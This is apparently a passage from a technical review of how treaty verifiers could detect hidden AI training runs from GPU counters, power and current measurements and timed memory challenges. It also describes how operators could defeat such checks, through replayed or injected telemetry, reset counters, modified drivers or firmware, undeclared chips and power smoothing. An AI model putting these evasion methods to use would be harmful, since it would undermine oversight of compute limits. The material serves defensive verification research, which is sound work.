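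Rahman and Tajdari support their argument with a study of Microsoft's cloud, which found that inference used less power than training. According to Vercellino and colleagues, who describe the same study in more detail, inference left about 21% of the power capacity unused and training only about 3%, even though individual inference servers had high peaks. Training servers work in step, so they peak together, whereas inference servers peak at different times. This pattern appears across many servers, so it would not help a verifier who had to judge a single chip.

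Counting the tokens would not fully fix the argument either, because inference energy per token varies by far more than threefold. Wang, Singh and colleagues found that serving 256 requests at once cut the energy per generated token by a factor of 17 to 72 compared with serving a single request. Storing the weights in 8-bit or 4-bit formats typically saved a further 30% to 39%. A verifier would have to know the model, the number format and the number of simultaneous requests to interpret a threefold difference in energy.

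The threefold ratio also shrinks for LoRA, the disguise that worked best. When a layer's weights are frozen, the backward pass only needs to compute the gradient for the layer's input. For most of the model's arithmetic, *LLM-PowerTrace* therefore counts about twice as many operations in the forward and backward passes together as in the forward pass alone.

The energy argument also poorly describes how the detector distinguishes training from inference. The researchers added cumulative energy to the features in round 3 and credit it with some of the later improvement. But the energy used in a 30-second window is the average power multiplied by 30 seconds, and the second forest deliberately excludes average power. If it also excludes cumulative energy, as the researchers' description implies, then energy plays no direct part in the decision between training and inference. If it includes cumulative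 energy, the forest has access to the absolute power level the researchers meant to exclude. Either way, the accuracy figures are evidence that the shape of the readings is informative, but they do not test whether total energy limits concealment.

### The explanation for the multi-GPU results

Disguised training on several GPUs was the easiest to detect, at 99.6% to 100% for left-out strategies. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the distinctive ways GPUs exchange data during training, and say their classifier learned to recognise the NVLink traffic of models split across GPUs. However, none of the nine readings measures NVLink, and they list NVLink throughput among the signals that a later monitor could add from DCGM.

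The detector may have picked up the gradient exchanges indirectly, from dips in power or utilization while the GPUs wait for one another. One-second readings would show these dips only roughly, because most exchanges would fall between two readings. The gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 GB at 16 bits, which an H100 can send over NVLink in about 30 milliseconds. Even for a 70-billion-parameter model, the largest the researchers trained, an exchange would take only about a third of a second.

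What the detector measures doesn't change the detection rates, but it does affect how far we should trust them in new cases. If the detector measured traffic, an evader would have to change how the GPUs cooperate, which is difficult and slow. If it measures dips in power, anything that smooths power draw could weaken it, and many operators have legitimate reasons to do that. Recording DCGM's NVLink fields together with the nine readings would show whether the detector's classifications follow the traffic.

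### What the tests left out

Rahman and Tajdari say that their inference runs did not include servers handling many users at once. This is the most important legitimate case, because AI companies do most of their inference this way. Such servers can draw nearly as much power as training, and their power use can also be periodic. Wang, Singh and colleagues found that when a server always has the same number of requests in progress, the requests tend to finish together and new ones start together, so power rises and falls with a period close to the time one answer takes. Answers often take several seconds, long enough for one-second readings to follow the cycle. Real users ask for answers of different lengths at different times, which should blur the cycle. The 3.06% false-positive rate does not measure how the detector would handle either situation. Rahman and Tajdari also do not report the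 detector's score on the 286 configurations they used to show that arithmetic intensity is not enough.

The paper's breakdown of its training runs also doesn't list reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning runs have long stretches of ordinary inference between weight updates, so they resemble the round 3 disguises that mixed training with inference, even though the developer isn't trying to hide anything. A detector that looks at 30 seconds at a time could correctly label most of the windows in such a run as inference.

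Each experiment ran on a single server with at most eight GPUs. Large training runs use thousands, connected by networks whose delays and traffic differ from those of NVLink. Rahman and Tajdari expect such runs to remain distinctive because they need so much communication, which seems plausible, but they did not test it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* considers whole data centres, but with simulated power data.

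The disguises also used PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models, without changing the kernels it runs on the GPU. An evader who wrote custom kernels would have much finer control over power and memory use. A cloud tenant would need rare skills to do this, but a state or a leading AI company has engineers who write kernels.

All nine GPU models were made by NVIDIA and date from 2020 or later. Other makers' chips report different readings. A detector trained on one NVIDIA consumer GPU did badly on NVIDIA data-centre chips, so a verifier should not expect a detector trained on NVIDIA hardware to work on Huawei chips. The verifier would need new recordings from Huawei chips, including recordings of disguised training.

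## Which readings survive an operator who controls drivers and firmware

Rahman and Tajdari's detection rates apply only if the detector receives genuine readings from the job that is running. An operator who can replay readings from a permitted job, such as inference, has no need to disguise the training. The classifier would correctly label the replayed readings as inference, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* points out that no improvement to the classifier can catch the replay.

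The readings a verifier can trust therefore depend on which parts of the machine the other party controls. A tenant controls the least and a host administrator controls more. An operator may also be able to modify the driver, run altered firmware or work on the hardware.

### Ways to falsify a record

| Kind of falsification | What the verifier receives | Innocent event that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
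| Withholding | A gap in the record | A profiling session or a crashed monitor |
| Resetting | A running total that has restarted from zero | A reboot or a reloaded driver |
| Replaying | Genuine readings from another time or another chip | A mislabelled file |
| Substituting | Invented or altered values | A software fault |
| Leaving chips out | Complete records for too few chips | Spare or broken chips |

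Resets can mislead a verifier even when nobody intends it. A GPU's energy total restarts whenever the driver reloads. An H100 running at 700 watts uses about 60 megajoules (MJ) a day. Suppose a verifier reads the total one day after the driver loads and again a week later, but the driver crashes and reloads three days after the first reading. The second reading covers only the last four days and comes to 242 MJ. Subtracting the first gives 181 MJ for the week, an average of 300 watts, although the chip drew 700 watts throughout. Because the second total is larger than the first, the verifier cannot detect the reload from these two readings. Daily readings would have shown the total falling. NVIDIA's list of fields marks certain memory-error counts as persistent, but not the energy total.

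An operator can substitute false readings without special software because DCGM has a feature for injecting test values. In a demonstration in NVIDIA's *Error Injection*, DCGM's health report shows an invented count of 99,999 PCIe errors as a real fault. The feature is off by default, and NVIDIA warns users to enable it only on isolated test machines because the injected values can reach monitoring programs. The default protects an honest operator from mistakes and outsiders, but it does not protect a verifier, because the administrator who runs DCGM can turn the feature on.

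Invented values must also be consistent with one another. For example, temperature follows power after a delay, and power depends on clock speed. Replayed readings easily pass consistency checks because a real chip produced them together.

An operator can hide computation without falsifying any values by leaving chips out of its records. If one with 10,000 H100s submits accurate records for 9,000, the other 1,000 could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days at half their peak speed. The verifier needs to know how many chips exist and which chip produced each record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that basic serial numbers are not robust against an adversary.

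### A tenant in a rented machine

A tenant can disguise its work but cannot change the chip's counters or firmware, so a cloud company can trust readings that it takes outside the tenant's virtual machine. When the company assigns a whole GPU to a virtual machine, the driver usually runs inside that machine. NVML gets its figures from the driver, so a monitoring program installed there depends on software the tenant controls.

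The company can avoid this by using the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for managing a server remotely. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes software that collects power and performance data from NVIDIA's DGX servers through this controller.

Confidential computing, in which the host's processor and the GPU use encryption and access controls to keep the machine's owner from reading a customer's data, may reduce what the cloud company can see. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, scanned about 4.2 million register locations on an H100 from the host. The share that returned a value other than zero or an error fell from 7.94% with the mode off to about 0.02% (1,042 locations) with it on, and nearly all the rest then returned zero. NVIDIA does not publish what those locations contain, so it is unclear how much activity data the cloud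 company could still read.

### An administrator of the host

An administrator who runs NVIDIA's official driver and firmware can still stop the monitoring program or edit its output, and may also be able to interfere with the chip itself. Gu and colleagues explain that with confidential computing off, administrators can read and modify the GPU's control registers and device memory from the host. Monfared and colleagues state that a privileged host can also reset, forge or suppress the counters. The public documentation does not establish how far this is possible for each counter, but a verifier would be unwise to assume it is impossible.

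An H100 signs one kind of report, used for attestation, with a key that only the chip holds. The report lists 64 records, each containing a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate. A valid report shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip is running the expected firmware.

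The attestation report does not contain counter readings, however, so an operator could hand over a valid one together with forged telemetry. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation on the newer Blackwell generation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. That measurement does not record what the chip did afterwards.

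Confidential computing was designed on the assumption that the host is the attacker and the customer's virtual machine is trustworthy. An AI developer that runs its own data centre is both the host and the customer, so it can run the virtual machine, including the driver that produces the readings, and still comply with every requirement of confidential computing.

### An operator with a modified driver

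An operator can modify the driver without finding a security flaw, because NVIDIA publishes the source code of the kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, and tells advanced users how to build their own copies. The Grace Hopper and Blackwell platforms require the open-source version (Armstrong, 2024, *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*). Publishing the code helps a verifier examine the official version, but it also gives operators a working base for a modified one.

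NVML, `nvidia-smi` and DCGM all depend on the driver, so an altered value can appear in all three, and their agreement doesn't show that a reading is correct. The verifier could supply its own monitoring program and have it sign each reading. The signature would show that the program sent the value, but not that the driver gave the program the correct one.

The management controller offers a partial check on the driver's readings, since its own readings do not pass through the driver. An operator would have to falsify both sets consistently. The operator also runs the controller, so comparing the two would catch a careless operator more often than a determined one.

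Attestation could also help. On Blackwell, the full check combines the GPU's report with a signed measurement of the virtual machine from the host's processor. If that measurement covered the driver, the verifier could reject unapproved drivers. The operator would have to run its machines in confidential mode, and the verifier would have to trust the processor's maker as well as NVIDIA.

### A party able to run altered firmware

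NVIDIA signs the firmware, which makes it much harder to change than the driver. When an H100 starts, code fixed in the hardware checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. That firmware helps check the piece after it, and so on. These checks cover the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip's resources and handles requests from the driver. The operator often installs this firmware as part of the driver package, but any change to it invalidates the signature, so the chip will not run it.

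An ordinary operator therefore needs a copy of NVIDIA's key or a flaw in the checking process, called secure boot. Apple and NVIDIA have both had secure boot failures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers with small budgets have several times defeated the hardware security of leading companies. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Some boot code is permanent, so the maker can't patch a flaw in it. Replacing the chips instead would cost $120 billion for four million H100s at $30,000 each.

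A government can search for flaws on a much larger scale than a company can. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a state that agrees to fit its chips with hardware that enforces a treaty's rules, then openly breaks the treaty. Such a state might assign thousands of experts to look for weaknesses, and could then exploit one software flaw across its entire fleet. Signed firmware still makes cheating expensive and uncertain for a company acting alone, especially if discovery would bring heavy penalties.

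### Chips made at home

A signature shows only that whoever holds the signing key approved the firmware. A state that can direct the chip's maker therefore doesn't need to find a security flaw. It can order the maker to sign firmware that reports false tensor activity, and the chip will accept it as genuine.

Attestation would not reveal the change either. Gu and colleagues describe how the verifier compares the hashes in a GPU's report with reference values it downloads from NVIDIA. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service that the certificates are still valid. A maker cooperating with the government under inspection could publish reference values that matched the altered firmware. Baker and colleagues add that malicious firmware might conceal itself, since firmware takes part in its own measurement.

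The value of a signature therefore depends on who made the chip and who is inspecting it.

| Chips | Verifier | What the signature is worth |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs in China | United States | Some assurance, since the Chinese government cannot direct NVIDIA and would need a flaw or a stolen key |
| NVIDIA GPUs in the United States | China | Little, since the US government might direct NVIDIA |
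| Huawei chips in China | United States | Little, since the Chinese government might direct Huawei |
| Google's TPUs in Google's data centres | Any outside regulator | Little, since the operator also designs the chips |

The last row shows that a government could face the same problem with its own companies, because a company that designs its own accelerators may control both the firmware and the data centre. For a US–China agreement, signatures on NVIDIA chips in China would be the most useful, but they would become less useful as Chinese developers moved to domestic chips.

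Operators, in turn, have reason to distrust firmware signed by a foreign maker. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a state might plant weaknesses in monitoring hardware to sabotage a rival's accelerators. China might therefore object to its data centres having to run whatever firmware an American company signs, even if this improved verification.

Domestic chips also raise a problem that accurate counters would not solve. Baker and colleagues note that an untrusted designer might publish false performance figures. The upper bound on training compute multiplies tensor activity by the chip's peak rate, so if the designer published half the true peak, an accurate reading of 50% would give half the correct bound. The operator could then exceed the legal limit while appearing to stay below it. The verifier would have to measure the chip's speed independently.

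### A party with physical access

Any operator that runs its own building has physical access to its chips, even if it cannot alter their firmware. The easiest way to exploit that access is to move chips out of the monitored area. This requires no electronics skill, and no security feature in the remaining chips would detect it.

Tampering with the inside of a chip is much harder. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's confidential computing does not aim to stop someone who opens the chip's package to reach its internal connections or memory. The layers are dense, and the attempt would probably destroy the chip. Other physical attacks may be easier. Monfared and colleagues cite practical, low-cost breaks of NVIDIA's confidential computing, and note that NVIDIA does not promise protection against advanced physical attacks.

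Whether a state could tamper with a whole fleet depends on the time and equipment each chip needs and on how many chips survive the tampering. If a modification took one technician an hour, 100,000 chips would take about 50 person-years of work, which a government could staff. Tampering would be much less feasible if each chip needed a week in a specialist laboratory.

### What survives at each level

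The table assumes NVIDIA's current hardware, which does not sign these readings. "Yes" means the verifier can trust the reported number. "Check" means the verifier cannot trust the number but can measure roughly the same thing from outside. "No" means the verifier can do neither. Each column after the first assumes the party also has the powers in the columns to its left. The tenant column assumes the cloud company takes its readings from outside the tenant's machine.

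| Reading | Tenant | Host administrator | Modified driver | Altered firmware | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor activity | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Memory traffic | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Link bytes | Yes | Partial check | Partial check | Partial check | Partial check, if guarded |
| Memory used | Yes | Partial check | Partial check | Partial check | Partial check, if guarded |
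| Power and energy | Yes | Check | Check | Check | Check, if guarded |
| Kernel activity | Yes | Partial check | Partial check | Partial check | Partial check, if guarded |

Readings lose the most reliability as soon as the operator controls the host, because it can then change them after they leave the chip. If the chip signed its readings, an administrator or a modified driver could still withhold them but could not alter them unnoticed, and they would become unreliable only if the firmware were compromised. Signing would help little with a Huawei chip in China or a TPU in Google's own data centre.

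Tensor activity and memory traffic, the most useful readings for recognising AI work, are also the hardest to check. Both describe events inside the chip's package, where no outside instrument counts them. Energy use and timing put only loose limits on the true values. Link bytes can be partly checked by monitoring the cables between servers, but this misses traffic that stays inside a server. Memory used and kernel activity can be partly checked with timed tests that show whether other work is competing for the chip.

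### The reported number and the physical effect

Altered firmware can report that a chip drew 240 watts when it drew 700, but the 700 watts still have to come in through a power cable and leave as heat. A chip training for an hour cannot also serve customers at full speed during that hour, whatever its utilization reading is. GPUs in different servers have to exchange data over a network to train one model together, and encryption hides the content of that traffic but not its volume.

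These effects limit which false records an operator can use without being detected. Suppose 10,000 H100s are secretly training at 700 watts each while the operator replays readings from lightly loaded decode, at 34% of rated power. The records would show 238 watts per chip, so the building would draw about 4.6 MW more than the records account for. A power probe or an ordinary electricity meter outside the operator's control would reveal the difference.

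If the operator instead replays readings from busy prefill servers, at 90% of rated power, the gap falls to 0.7 MW. Training often draws less than the chip's limit, which would narrow the gap further, and the verifier might then be unable to distinguish it from ordinary differences between chips. A physical measurement of total energy is therefore good at exposing a false claim that chips were idle or lightly used, but much worse when the false claim is about what busy chips were doing.

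An operator can also raise these effects more easily than lower them. It can waste electricity or send meaningless data between servers at little cost beyond the power bill, but to reduce the energy or traffic of a training run it must train more slowly or change the method. Low readings on an outside instrument are therefore stronger evidence against training than high readings are for it, although low traffic between servers does not rule out training inside each server.

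The operator may also tamper with the outside instrument, so the last column of the table lists a guard as a requirement. A meter is easier to protect than a counter because the verifier can choose its maker, keep its keys and inspect it without learning anything about the chip's design.

### Whether to assume trusted counters

Rahman and Tajdari assume that the counters are protected, and acknowledge that software alone can't protect them. Their experiments show what a regulator would gain if engineers built this protection.

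Monfared and colleagues describe four settings, which differ in how much of the host and the GPU the verifier can trust, and concentrate on the one where it can trust neither. They doubt that secure hardware will solve the problem, because researchers have repeatedly broken the protected environments that Intel and AMD built into their processors. They argue that even with NVIDIA's confidential computing switched on, nothing guarantees an accurate account of how the chip's resources were used. Working without that trust leaves them with weaker evidence. They describe their signals as heuristic indicators, not proofs, and a sign that a chip is busy does not show that it is training.

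Rahman and Tajdari regard the two approaches as complementary, which seems right within the limits of the experiments. The practical disagreement is over whether anyone can protect the counters from an operator who controls the drivers and firmware. Baker and colleagues think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, though they say existing ones might be good enough and a long effort could improve them. They also note that a verifier who trusted the on-chip counters would not need external sensors to estimate compute use.

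Protected counters are a reasonable goal for a regulator whose companies buy NVIDIA chips, because the operator doesn't make the chip and a company caught defeating the protection would face its own country's courts. Between states that make their own chips, Monfared and colleagues' assumption is safer. Even their timed tests depend on knowing the chip's true speed, so a verifier would need to establish the speed of a chip made by the state it is checking before it could interpret the results.

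## Measurements that do not depend on the chip's own reports

A verifier who trusts neither the operator's software nor the chip's firmware can look for evidence that doesn't depend on either. Researchers have tried measuring a chip's electricity use with instruments, and timing its answers to puzzles that it can solve quickly only when it is running little else. These methods don't produce a tensor-core percentage, but they can show that a reported percentage is false.

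### Current in the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, published in September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil around the power cables of one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The coil senses current through its magnetic field, so an inspector can fit one without cutting a cable. They sampled the signal 10 million times a second in five-second recordings. The coil doesn't respond to steady current, so the recordings show how the current fluctuated but not how much power the chip drew.

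The 930 recordings cover 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Each model ran inference and three forms of training: ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which several batches precede each update. The detector was a pair of random forests, as in Rahman and Tajdari's work on NVML readings, and most of its features describe how the signal is distributed across frequencies. On models absent from its training data, it correctly classified 97% of recordings as training, inference or other work. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

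The high sampling rate was unnecessary. Nearly all the signal from AI work lies below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples a second, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, which appears as a brief drop in current between stretches of heavy arithmetic. The drop was easy to find because Gargiulo and Kulp chose batch counts that put at least one complete update in every five-second training recording. A large model may go longer between updates, in which case a verifier would have to record for longer. Their inference runs also covered only prefill, not decode, and the current in a real service may dip for other reasons.

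They then recorded 680 traces of training under four disguises. The table shows how often the detector recognised them when it had been trained only on the undisguised recordings, and when it had also been trained on the other three disguises. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Disguise | Detector trained on undisguised work | Detector also trained on the other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the optimizer update into pieces between inference passes | 100% | 100% |
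| Throttling the training | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training steps with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA steps with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same LoRA disguise, with an extra detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

LoRA did worst because its update takes up only about 1% of a five-second recording, too little to change features averaged over the whole. The extra rule looks for the update directly by comparing the 20 milliseconds of lowest current with the typical level. If the dip is deep enough and most of its signal lies below 10 kHz, the rule relabels the recording as training. The frequency condition excludes idle moments, which have a different spectrum.

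Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold so that no innocent recording triggered it. When they set the threshold on some of the recordings and tested it on the rest, the rule added some false alarms. They designed the rule after seeing how LoRA escaped detection, and did not test it against an evader who knew about it. Such an evader could combine two of the disguises by splitting the LoRA update into pieces much shorter than 20 milliseconds, which would make the dip shallower.

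Kimpson later ran two of their published detectors on his own recordings from an H200. The detector trained on disguises flagged all of the legitimate prefill as training. The one trained without them flagged only 2.4% of the prefill but missed every window of one hidden training run. His sampling rate and filtering differed from theirs, which may explain some of these errors. A verifier should still expect to retest such a detector on each new installation.

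### Comparing NVML with a wall meter

A meter that measures total power can check the chip's own power readings. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 into a smart plug that logged power once a second. They ran 49 workloads and matched 13,571 pairs of readings from the plug and NVML.

On the idle machine and 12 ordinary workloads, which supplied 3,698 of the pairs, the best-fitting line was:

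wall power = 0.97 × NVML power + 76 watts

A slope near 1 means that each extra watt NVML reported for the GPU appeared as about one extra watt at the wall. The 76 watts cover the rest of the computer. Individual readings were typically 38 watts off the line, so the two measurements agree better on average than from second to second. A power supply loses some energy as heat, which by itself should push the slope a little above 1, so either NVML read slightly high or the rest of the computer used less power when the GPU was busiest.

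With the disguised training runs included, the slope rose to 1.50. Some of the disguises made the host's processor work hard, which raised the power drawn outside the GPU from 68–80 watts to 180–230 watts. NVML does not measure the host's processor, so only the wall meter showed this increase. The effect would be harder to see in a data centre. In a server with eight 700-watt GPUs, an extra 100 to 160 watts is only 2% to 3% of what the GPUs draw, so a verifier would probably need a separate meter on the processor's supply.

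Untampered readings can also disagree with a meter. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), a study of the readings behind `nvidia-smi`, cites an earlier comparison in which energy figures from NVML were wrong by as much as 73%. A verifier therefore has to know how much each chip model's readings normally differ from a meter's before treating a mismatch as a sign of forgery.

### From reported activity to a range of power

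The same meter can test readings other than power, because computation uses energy. Suppose an operator reports that an A100 performed 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about a third of its peak. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, measured the energy of each such operation at between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The figure depends mostly on the numbers being multiplied, since multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. The reported work therefore needs 110 to 219 watts, and the chip's overhead adds 60 to 101 watts, so the total should be between 170 and 320 watts. If the meter shows 390 watts, the report is false or incomplete.

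A total inside the range is much weaker evidence that the report is true. The operator could run the declared work on data that takes little energy to process, keep the overhead low, and use only 170 watts. Hidden work could then use another 150 watts before the total looked suspicious. The hidden operation that needs the least energy, an 8-bit multiplication of zeros, uses about 0.51 picojoules, so 150 watts would power some 290 trillion hidden operations a second, nearly three times the declared work.

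Kimpson and colleagues calculated the worst case of hidden work for any level of declared work. They express the hidden work as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. This share can exceed 1 because an A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

| What the verifier can rely on, each row adding to the one above | Most hidden work that the energy total cannot exclude |
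|---|---|
| The declared work ran, in the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier reran the declared work on matching hardware at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Each hidden operation costs at least as much as in two tested pieces of a real language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

These are upper limits, and a real cheater may not reach them. In the researchers' attack, a run with hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity drew the same energy as an honest run, so the true worst case for a verifier in the first row is between 0.41 and 1.16.

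Computing on zeros trains nothing, so the first row overstates how much useful work could be hidden. If the verifier assumes that the hidden work also runs at 16 bits, as training usually does, the limit falls from 1.16 to 0.66. The second row is the hardest to achieve. A chip's voltage rises with its clock speed, and the researchers estimate that this can change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. If the verifier does not know the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves the limit near 1. The chip reports its clock speed, but that reading is also in doubt. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock signal, but nobody has yet shown that this works for verification.

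Even the strictest row leaves room for a forbidden run. If the same 5.9% share of capacity held for 10,000 A100s, which the researchers do not claim, it would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about two months. The measurements all came from A100s in one computing cluster, and the researchers read the energy from the chip's own counter, which they trusted as a laboratory instrument. A meter on the supply would also include power conversion and cooling, which would widen the range.

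### How a forger would respond

A verifier can narrow the range by using more of the reported readings, since memory traffic and clock speed also affect power. *EnergAIzer* (2026) estimates an A100's power from how busy each of its units is, with an average error of 3.1% to 3.8% on the types of kernel it tested. Power is harder to predict for unfamiliar work. *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (2025) fitted power models to DCGM readings, and the errors were largest when a model fitted to Llama was used to predict the power of plain matrix multiplication. Models fitted to a mixture of workloads had the smallest errors, so the verifier would need calibration runs of every kind of work the operator is allowed to do.

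An operator who knows about the power check can hide training by reporting permitted work that draws the same power. Busy inference will often match, because a GPU with a steady supply of offline requests draws close to its rated power whichever model it runs, as *WattGPU* (2026) found for 42 language models on several GPUs.

The timing of power changes is harder to fake than the power level. If the meter takes several readings a second and training makes power dip every two seconds, a forged record has to include innocent activity that would cause those dips. A recording of real inference from another day would have dips at the wrong times. The operator would have to build a record to match the training run's actual power, or smooth the power with extra work or a battery.

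### Comparing current with declared work

A verifier can instead check whether the current looks like the declared work, without trying to recognise training. Kimpson tested this method, which he calls a signature check, on an H200 with a Rogowski coil in November 2026. The operator declares what the chip will run, and the verifier records the current while the chip runs only that. Software learns the range of normal patterns from these recordings and raises an alarm when later ones fall outside it, so it needs no examples of hidden training.

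Kimpson's declared work was decode, prefill and idling, using one small language model with 168 million parameters. He used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recordings at random and gives a high score to any that separate from the rest after few splits. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows containing disguised training. He also hid 188 bursts of training, lasting 5 to 240 seconds, inside declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, typically three seconds after the first training step began.

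The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the hardware was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on a busy service. For decode, the data are compatible with as many as 6.3 false alarms an hour, which would overwhelm the inspectors of a large data centre. Kimpson also left out LoRA mixed with inference, the disguise that was hardest to detect in both earlier studies.

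The method depends on an honest reference recording, but the operator runs the chip while the verifier makes the recording. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from 340 windows of declared work. When he added 18 windows of training to them, the monitor stopped detecting the hardest of his hidden runs, in which training and inference shared the chip as separate processes. The monitor raised no extra alarms to warn the verifier, and it still flagged ordinary training, so a verifier who tested it with an ordinary training run would have concluded that it worked. The verifier should instead test it with hidden training that closely resembles the declared work, and find some way to watch the operator during the reference recording.

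Mistakenly leaving a declared workload out of the reference is usually less dangerous. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor's alarm was on for nearly all of the idle time, which a verifier would notice at once.

An alarm shows only that the work differed from the declaration. Scientific programs set it off almost continuously, and so did training runs that discarded every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly found during a nuclear inspection, which prompts questions before anyone alleges a violation. A company serving many models would have to declare and record all of them, and nobody has tested how well the method works in that case.

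### One meter for a whole building

A meter on a building's power supply is easier to install and guard than a coil on every GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by the same researchers as the energy study, tests what such a meter could detect, using simulated power data. Their program cuts the record into 16-second pieces, finds the strong frequencies in each, and looks for one that persists while drifting slowly, as the rhythm of training steps does. It flagged at least 96% of five-minute recordings containing an undisguised training run, with false alarms on 1% of the others.

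The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Rahman and Tajdari's smart plug takes one reading a second, and at that rate detection fell to 33%.

The best disguise randomly varied the amount of work between updates. It hid up to 73% of five-minute recordings from the program, which still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In a trial with a 30-million-parameter model, the disguise needed 93% more computation to train the model equally well. Batteries could be a cheaper disguise, charging and discharging in time with the training steps to keep the load flat. The verifier would have to place its meter between the batteries and the chips. The program detects any strong rhythm, whatever causes it, and the researchers note that a large group of prefill servers might produce one.

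### Timed challenges

Power measurements need an instrument on site, but Monfared and colleagues look for evidence that a verifier can collect over a network. The verifier sends a puzzle containing a fresh random number, so the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance, and measures how long the correct answer takes to arrive. If other work is using the same part of the chip, the answer arrives late.

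They built four probes, each loading a different part of the chip.

| Probe | What the chip has to do | What it loads | Chip tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try inputs until one has a hash below a target | General-purpose cores and device memory | T4 |
| Verifiable delay function | Square a large number over and over | General-purpose cores | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply random matrices until the result's hash is below a target | Tensor cores | H100 |
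| Memory residency | Hash random data stored in device memory | Device memory | H100 |

The proof-of-work probe has the GPU solve puzzles like those in cryptocurrency mining, using a hash function that needs a lot of memory. Each try succeeds by chance, so the standard deviation of the time to a solution is as large as the average. The average of 20 solutions is uncertain by about 22%, and a verifier would need roughly 400 solutions to detect a 10% slowdown reliably. Solutions took longer when a language model ran on the same T4 GPU, and a 9 GB model slowed them more than a 2 GB one.

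The delay function gives much steadier times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra cores cannot speed up a single chain. The probe runs many separate chains to fill the chip. A short proof lets the verifier check the answer without repeating the squarings. This probe measures the general-purpose cores, which do little of the arithmetic in AI.

The matrix puzzle is closest to AI work. Multiplying two of the test's 32,768 × 32,768 matrices takes about 70 trillion operations. The verifier checks the result C = AB with Freivalds' algorithm, which compares A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r and takes about 6 billion operations. A wrong result passes one comparison at most half the time, so it passes five at most one time in 32. Because GPUs round their results, the verifier has to allow small differences. Larger language models running on the same H100 delayed the answers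 more.

An operator who controls the host can evade all three probes by pausing its hidden job when a puzzle arrives, answering at full speed, and then resuming the job. Sending puzzles continuously prevents this but takes up capacity the chip would otherwise use for its owner's work. In ten-minute tests, Monfared and colleagues found that continuous probes noticeably raised power use, and that the proof-of-work and delay-function probes also noticeably slowed the language models running beside them.

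### The memory-residency test

The fourth probe avoids this problem by testing device memory, which a pause does not free. The verifier has the operator fill 60 GB of an H100's device memory with random data, which cannot be compressed. The verifier then sends challenges at unpredictable times, up to two minutes apart. Each challenge requires a hash that reads the stored data in a random order set by that challenge. The chip can read the data quickly if they are still in device memory. If the operator has moved them to the host's memory to make room for something else, they have to come back over PCIe, which takes longer. In 550 measurements, response times in the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds and did not overlap. The researchers also found a clear difference over a network.

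When a 72-billion-parameter model ran on the same chip, the model and the test data did not both fit, so some of the data moved to the host and the answers slowed visibly. The test uses very little power or computing time because it runs only occasionally.

An honest operator has to give up 60 of the chip's 80 GB of memory, so the test suits chips that are supposed to be idle or lightly used. A company serving a large model needs that memory for its weights and KV cache, so it would fail the test just as a company training one would.

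The test can check a counter reading directly. If an operator reports that 10 GB of an H100's memory is in use, the chip has room for the 60 GB of test data, and a slow answer contradicts the report. A pass is less informative because a large model spread over many chips could still train in the remaining 20 GB of each, though less efficiently.

Monfared and colleagues moved the data only to the host's memory. Another GPU in the same server could supply it over NVLink at about 450 GB/s, seven times as fast as PCIe, which might reduce the gap to around 50 milliseconds. This would tie up a second chip, so it would mainly help an operator with chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Undeclared chips would also help against the other probes, since one could answer puzzles on behalf of a busy GPU of the same model. The researchers propose a fingerprint based on rounding differences to identify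 which model of GPU answered, but it cannot distinguish two chips of the same model.

The probes can show that a chip is occupied but not whether it is training. The competing jobs were language models, and the researchers report no comparison between training and inference. They also did not measure how often the probes would wrongly flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one, and leave the choice of thresholds to future work. The clear separation in the residency test is encouraging, but the test compares data entirely in device memory with data entirely outside it. An operator who moved out only a tenth of the data would produce a much smaller delay.

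### Network taps

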